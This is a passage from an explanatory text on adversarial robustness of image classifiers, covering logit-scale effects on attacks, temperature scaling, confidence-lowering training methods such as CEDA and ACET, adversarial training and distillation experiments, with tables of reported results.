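A plain logit difference still depends on scale, since multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the difference by 100. To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divide it by another difference:

loss = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

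For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and −1, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4, and it stays −0.4 if all three logits are multiplied by 100. The loss becomes positive exactly when the classifier mislabels the picture. A targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class logit with the target class's logit and slightly changes the denominator.

This loss is part of AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning. One of the four uses cross-entropy, and another, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under attacks that can change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels.

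| Training method | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Untargeted logit-ratio attack | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| Alternative to softmax cross-entropy | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 71.4% | 49.4% | 36.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.0% |

Croce and Hein showed directly that saturation mattered for the first network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant alone made the cross-entropy attack much more effective. For the next two networks, the large differences between attacks could also have other causes.

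For the last network, cross-entropy did slightly better than the untargeted logit ratio. This fits the finding in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) that few logit gaps exceed 5 after adversarial training. At a gap of 5, 1 − p is still about 0.7%, far too large to round to zero. The paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had much larger gaps but got every image wrong under attack, while the adversarially trained one still got 41.5% right. Larger gaps therefore don't show that one network is more robust than another, although within the adversarially trained network, attacks failed more often on images with larger gaps.

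Saturation still distorted results in 2025. Yu and colleagues retested the neural-level-sets network with 100-step attacks and measured 79.1% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but 40.1% when it used a logit difference. For 13 of the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested with the same limit on the change to each pixel value, accuracy was 1.2 to 3.4 points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under AutoAttack.

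They fix this by rescaling the logits before every step to give the gap that makes the gradient largest. With two classes, that gap is about 1.28. For a photograph with a gap of 20, this means dividing the logits by about 16, which makes the gradient nearly 7 million times larger. With this change, the cross-entropy attack reduced the neural-level-sets network's accuracy to 40.1% too.

Yu and colleagues also attribute the smaller differences to rounding, which is less convincing. If those networks have gaps as small as the ones Seguin and colleagues measured, rounding would change the correct class's entry by only about one part in 100,000. Rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class in the loss, which could explain a few points by itself.

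### Searching with only the scores

A searcher without access to the network's weights may see only its probabilities. If these are exact, the searcher can still recover the logit difference z_y − z_t, because it equals ln(p_y/p_t). Rounding destroys this information. If a two-class service reports four decimal places, every logit difference above 9.9 appears as 1.0000 and 0.0000. For a photograph whose difference starts at 14 and falls steadily to zero at the decision boundary, the searcher must cover about 30% of the distance before the reported scores change.

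In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made attacks on a film-review classifier less successful by dividing its logits by a small temperature. This raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any predicted labels, so its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89.0%. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under an attack that swaps words, and from 20.1% to 65.6% under one that alters characters.

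Every adversarial text that fools the original classifier would also fool the sharpened one. With two classes, sharpening also preserves which of two altered texts gets the lower probability for the correct label, so an attack that only compares texts should work just as well until rounding makes those probabilities equal. Raina and colleagues call the gain in robustness an illusion and found that adjusting the temperature before the attack removed most of it. They recommend this adjustment in all robustness tests because some training methods cause the same overconfidence by accident.

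Defenders can also distort the scores on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a new random factor at every query, which preserves the label but makes scores hard to compare across queries. Suppose a helpful change lowers the logit gap from 5.0 to 4.9 while the factor rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The searcher sees the gap grow from 4.5 to 5.4 and rejects the change. The method improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80%.

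Such a defence doesn't move the decision boundary, so we can't use it to judge how close the mistakes are. It can still make the search much harder for an outsider. The outsider can ignore the scores and use only the labels, which random scaling leaves intact, but Dashtbani and colleagues note that label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

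## Experiments that lower confidence away from the data

A network's confidence away from the data and its vulnerability to adversarial examples can change separately, although adversarial training tends to lower both. A network trained to assign low confidence to nearly all randomly drawn noise will still make high-confidence mistakes on slightly altered photographs. Some networks that resist such alterations assign 100% confidence to noise that an optimiser has adjusted.

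### Dividing every logit by the same number

The simplest way to lower confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T. People usually choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held out from training. Guo and colleagues found that this often improved calibration the most, even compared with more complicated methods.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it "dog".

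| Picture | Logits for cat, dog and truck | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 3, −1 | cat, 99.9% | cat, 74% |
| Altered | 4, 12, −3 | dog, 99.97% | dog, 80% |

At T = 5, the altered picture's logits become 0.8, 2.4 and −0.6. Dog still has the highest logit, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The network is less confident in its mistake, but the attack still works. The correct prediction on the original picture has lost even more confidence than the wrong one, so rejecting low-confidence pictures wouldn't help here.

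Temperature scaling can greatly change how much of the cube gets confident labels. At T = 1, the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.5 gives at least 90% confidence to 78% of static. At T = 5, the gap needed for 90% confidence rises from 2.2 to 11, and the share drops to 17%. The near-tie band becomes five times as wide, but the tie surface at its center doesn't move, so every photograph is as close to a mistake as before. The level of confidence on most of the input space therefore can't by itself make a classifier robust or vulnerable.

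In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature T always makes a classifier's probabilities more uncertain, as measured by entropy. They also prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves every predicted label unchanged. In one case they analyse, a classifier labels every held-out image correctly. Its loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so calibration would push its confidence towards 100% on almost every input, including static.

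Very low confidence can also make a network look more robust than it is. Raina and colleagues raised the temperature of their film-review classifier until its average confidence was 50.00007%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews didn't change, but its accuracy under the attack that alters characters rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. As with the sharpened classifier, the gain doesn't reflect real robustness. The probabilities barely change from one review to another, so they provide little information for choosing which changes to make in the attack.

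Differences in logit scale can also mislead us when we compare networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks both with and without temperature scaling because scale can hide other trends in calibration. If one network is less confident than another on noise, we should check whether it is also less confident on photographs.

### Retraining on fooling images

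Another approach is to teach a network which inputs to reject. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned fooling images and trained a new network with these images as an extra class. They then evolved images against the new network to see whether it was harder to fool.

On MNIST, retraining the network with an extra class for fooling images did not stop evolution from finding new ones. The class started with 6,000 images, about as many as there are training images of each digit, and grew by 1,000 in each later round. By the fifteenth round, it made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

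For ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence of the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as a normal class has. Retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the two datasets differ because the evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of image-generating program by choosing the ones they liked. The network classified 45 of them as fooling images. It had learned to detect the program's style, whether or not a picture looked like anything.

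The ImageNet result is therefore narrow. Evolving separate pixels had mostly failed against the original network while gradient ascent succeeded, so protection against one kind of search doesn't imply protection against another.

### Lowering confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that lower confidence on noise without adding a class. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds a second term to the usual loss:

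average over training images of −ln p_y(x) + λ · average over noise images of max_k ln p_k(z)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, where y is the correct class. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on a noise image z. It is smallest, at −ln K, when all K classes get the same probability.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) applies the second term to the most confident image it can find near each noise image:

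λ · average over noise images of max_u max_k ln p_k(u), where u differs from z by at most 0.3 in each pixel value

Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of every training batch was noise of the blurred kind described earlier. They used 40 gradient steps to search for u during training. For the tests, they generated new noise and used 200 steps. The table shows average confidence.

| Training data | Noise, CEDA or ACET | Optimised noise, CEDA | Optimised noise, ACET | Adversarial examples, standard | Adversarial examples, CEDA | Adversarial examples, ACET |
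|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| SVHN | 10.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.3% |

Both methods brought confidence on noise down to chance. But on the three colour datasets, an optimiser starting from this noise still raised the CEDA networks' confidence to between 94.6% and 98.5%. A network can therefore have chance-level confidence on every noise image in a large sample even though an optimiser can reach a confident region from most of them.

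ACET largely prevented this, at least against the search that Hein and colleagues used. But training confidence to stay flat around noise also leaves little gradient for a search to follow, so the 200-step search could have missed confident images that a different search would find.

The ACET network for CIFAR-10 was almost as confident on test images as the standard one, averaging 94.8% compared with 94.9%, and its error rate was slightly lower, at 8.4% instead of 8.9%. A change of temperature could not explain its improvement on noise, because no temperature could reduce confidence to chance on noise while leaving it unchanged on photographs. A network could therefore match the standard one's accuracy without being highly confident on noise.

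ACET also lowered confidence on unblurred static. In the scaling experiment described earlier, static had to be multiplied by a median of 45.3 before the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET reached 99.9% confidence, compared with 8.1 for the standard network. After clipping to the valid range, 3.4% of these images still got more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% of images for the standard network. For SVHN the figure with ACET was still 50.2%, so that network remained confident on many nearly white images.

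ACET's effect on unfamiliar photographs differed between networks. On classroom scenes, it cut the SVHN network's average confidence from 72.2% to 14.8%, but the CIFAR-10 network's hardly changed, going from 73.8% to 74.5%. Classroom scenes have much more in common with CIFAR-10 photographs than with SVHN's house numbers, and Hein and colleagues found that confidence was generally harder to reduce on images similar to the training data.

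### Less confident mistakes are still mistakes

The attack used to make the adversarial examples in the last three columns could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. CEDA barely lowered confidence on these examples. ACET lowered it on all four datasets, although, like CEDA, it did not use altered photographs in training. Hein and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because ACET aims to lower confidence only far from the training data, and adversarial examples lie close to it.

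Lower confidence helps only if a system can reject images. Suppose it rejects every image below the confidence level that 95% of real test images exceed. With ACET, it would still accept 27.9% of adversarial examples on SVHN, 59.0% on CIFAR-10, 78.2% on MNIST and 97.5% on CIFAR-100. The rate is so high on CIFAR-100 because the network is also unsure about many real images. On this dataset, a random adversarial example gets higher confidence than a random test image about 73% of the time.

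Rejecting an altered photograph also doesn't recover its correct label. ACET never trains a network to label altered photographs correctly, because it alters only noise images, which have no correct label. If a system must label every picture, a wrong label with 36.9% confidence is as harmful as one with 100%.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

The extra class in the fooling-image experiment had an ordinary logit. Far along a ray in a ReLU network, such a logit grows at a constant rate, like all the others, so one of the original classes may grow faster and win. Rashid and colleagues solve this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the last layer's features G_1, …, G_d:

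z_extra = w_1·G_1² + … + w_d·G_d² + b

Every weight w_j in this formula is positive. The original logits are still ordinary weighted sums of the features.

Suppose there is only one feature, G, and the logits are 3G for an original class and 0.01G² for the extra one. At G = 10, the original class has a logit of 30 and the extra class has a logit of 1. The two logits are equal at G = 300, and at G = 1,000 the extra class has the larger logit, 10,000 compared with 3,000.

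Rashid and colleagues prove that, with the extra class added, confidence in an original class can never tend to 100% along a ray, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class wins along almost every ray. This second result holds if at least one feature keeps growing along the ray, which is normally the case.

They trained the extra class on 300,000 varied photographs and compared it with two simpler methods. One used an ordinary extra class, and the other, outlier exposure, trained the network to give every class equal probability on unfamiliar photographs. The table shows how many unfamiliar inputs each CIFAR-10 network accepted at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar test images.

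| Inputs | Standard | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | Squared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static multiplied by 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Static moved 10,000 units | 99.7% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Six collections inside the cube | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The improvement far outside the cube came from the squared features, as the proof implies. Inside the cube, the ordinary extra class did just as well, so the improvement there probably came from training on additional photographs. The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial examples, which lie inside the cube and close to the training data. Rashid and colleagues suggest adding adversarial examples to the training set in future work.

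### Training for correct labels under attack

Adversarial training approaches the problem from the other direction. It looks for the most damaging change to each training photograph and trains the network to give the result the correct label:

average over training images of max_δ [−ln p_y(x + δ)], where δ changes each pixel value by at most ε

Nothing in this loss refers to noise or asks for low confidence, but networks trained this way usually become less confident. A linear classifier with two classes shows why. The most damaging change lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, so a photograph with gap m has the loss

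ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

With 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and a limit of 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, the attack lowers the gap by 9.6.

| Gap before the attack | Gap after the attack | Adversarial loss | Adversarial loss if w and b are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 1.82 | 3.31 |

In ordinary training, doubling the weights would lower the loss for both photographs. In adversarial training, it would lower the loss for the photograph that already resists the attack and raise it for the one that doesn't. As long as the attack can flip the predictions on many training images, training favors small logits. In this account, low confidence results from the classifier's remaining vulnerability and is not the source of its robustness.

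Seguin and colleagues found that, as expected, adversarial training lowered both the highest logits of a small residual network and its logit gaps, many of which were close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the network became more robust, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.5% to 74.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 19.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to 49.1%.

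Late in training, however, the highest logits on the CIFAR-10 training images became large again while the network remained highly robust, so a network doesn't need small logits to be robust. The logits may have grown because the network by then classified most training images correctly even under attack, which meant that larger logits lowered the loss again.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with normally trained networks of the same design. The robust networks were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong. Under a gradient attack, the normal networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

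The calibration figures in that study are harder to use. It reports an average calibration error of 0.67 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for the normal networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. But a network that is right about 95% of the time and almost always highly confident can't have an average calibration error much above 0.05, so the figures must measure something other than the usual calibration error.

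Two of the designs had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training. One keeps the last layer's features and weights at a fixed length, and the other combines three networks. A network's design can therefore lower its confidence without making it robust.

### Robust networks that are certain about noise

Galloway and colleagues argue that an overconfident network is more likely to be vulnerable, and suggest judging robustness partly by confidence on noise, but their own experiments provide a counterexample. They tested adversarially trained networks that Madry and colleagues had published for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Starting from faint noise, they used 100 gradient steps to raise the probability of each class separately. The robust networks reached 100% confidence for all ten classes, just as the unprotected ones did. A few of the resulting MNIST images faintly resembled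 digits, but most of the images were unrecognisable.

Strong weight decay worked much better against this search. For a small MNIST network trained with it, the same kind of search produced images that looked like plausible digits, and the network's confidence on the examples shown was only 35% to 52%. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with both weight decay and adversarial training, confidence on the optimised images was 29% to 54%.

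| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Confidence on optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | about 88% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Small network with strong weight decay | 56% | about 40% | 29–54% |

The two networks are similarly robust, but a search from noise can make one much more confident than the other. We can't attribute the difference to weight decay alone, because the networks also differ in size and in the details of their adversarial training. Weight decay also shrinks the weights, which tends to shrink the logits everywhere, much as a higher temperature would. Some of the drop may therefore be due to lower confidence on all inputs, including photographs.

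This result also complicates the trend Salvatore and colleagues found across 18 networks, where a search from static had to travel farther to reach the confident regions of more robust networks. A more distant region can still be easy for an optimiser to reach.

### How robust networks are now

Even the best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard fail on many images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of the leaderboard's 186 robust networks with ordinary networks on unaltered images. The last column below uses an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

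| Images and limit on the attack | Networks | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

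The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the 8-level limit labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. An attacker can therefore change the network's label on about a fifth of the images it gets right. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, with the same basic design. The CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not reflect more recent progress.

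Recent work on confidence and robustness still mostly alters training photographs. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026) looks for changes that distort the whole set of class probabilities as much as possible, instead of only lowering the probability of the correct class. It finds them with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities change in each direction. With two classes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the method should differ from ordinary adversarial training mainly when there are many classes. The method is meant to keep predictions stable near photographs, not to lower confidence on noise.

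### Removing robustness while keeping confidence the same

Temperature scaling changes confidence and leaves the labels alone. Seguin and colleagues did nearly the opposite, using a method in which one network learns from another. An adversarially trained "teacher" produced logits for unaltered photographs, and a new "student" network learned to reproduce them. The student gained considerable robustness without ever training on an altered image. (In defensive distillation, by contrast, the teacher is an ordinary network.)

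They then changed the teacher's logits before the student learned from them. In one version, they kept the highest few and randomly shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. Shuffling doesn't change the total in the softmax formula, so each photograph keeps the same confidence. If the top two logits stay in place, the logit gap also stays the same. In another version, they replaced the logits below the highest few with their average.

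Slight changes of this kind reduced the student's robustness and sometimes removed it. The student therefore needs to learn which wrong classes each photograph resembles, not just copy the teacher's confidence. Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple penalties on large logits are unlikely to produce robust networks. Earlier studies they cite found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, mainly hides the gradient and stops only a few kinds of attack.

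These experiments show that lowering confidence alone doesn't reliably make a network robust, but they don't directly test the explanation by Salvatore and colleagues. None of their 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its confident regions. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional confident regions, without using altered photographs, then measure how many labels an attack could still flip. ACET comes close, but it lowers confidence only around one kind of noise, so large confident regions could remain elsewhere in the cube.
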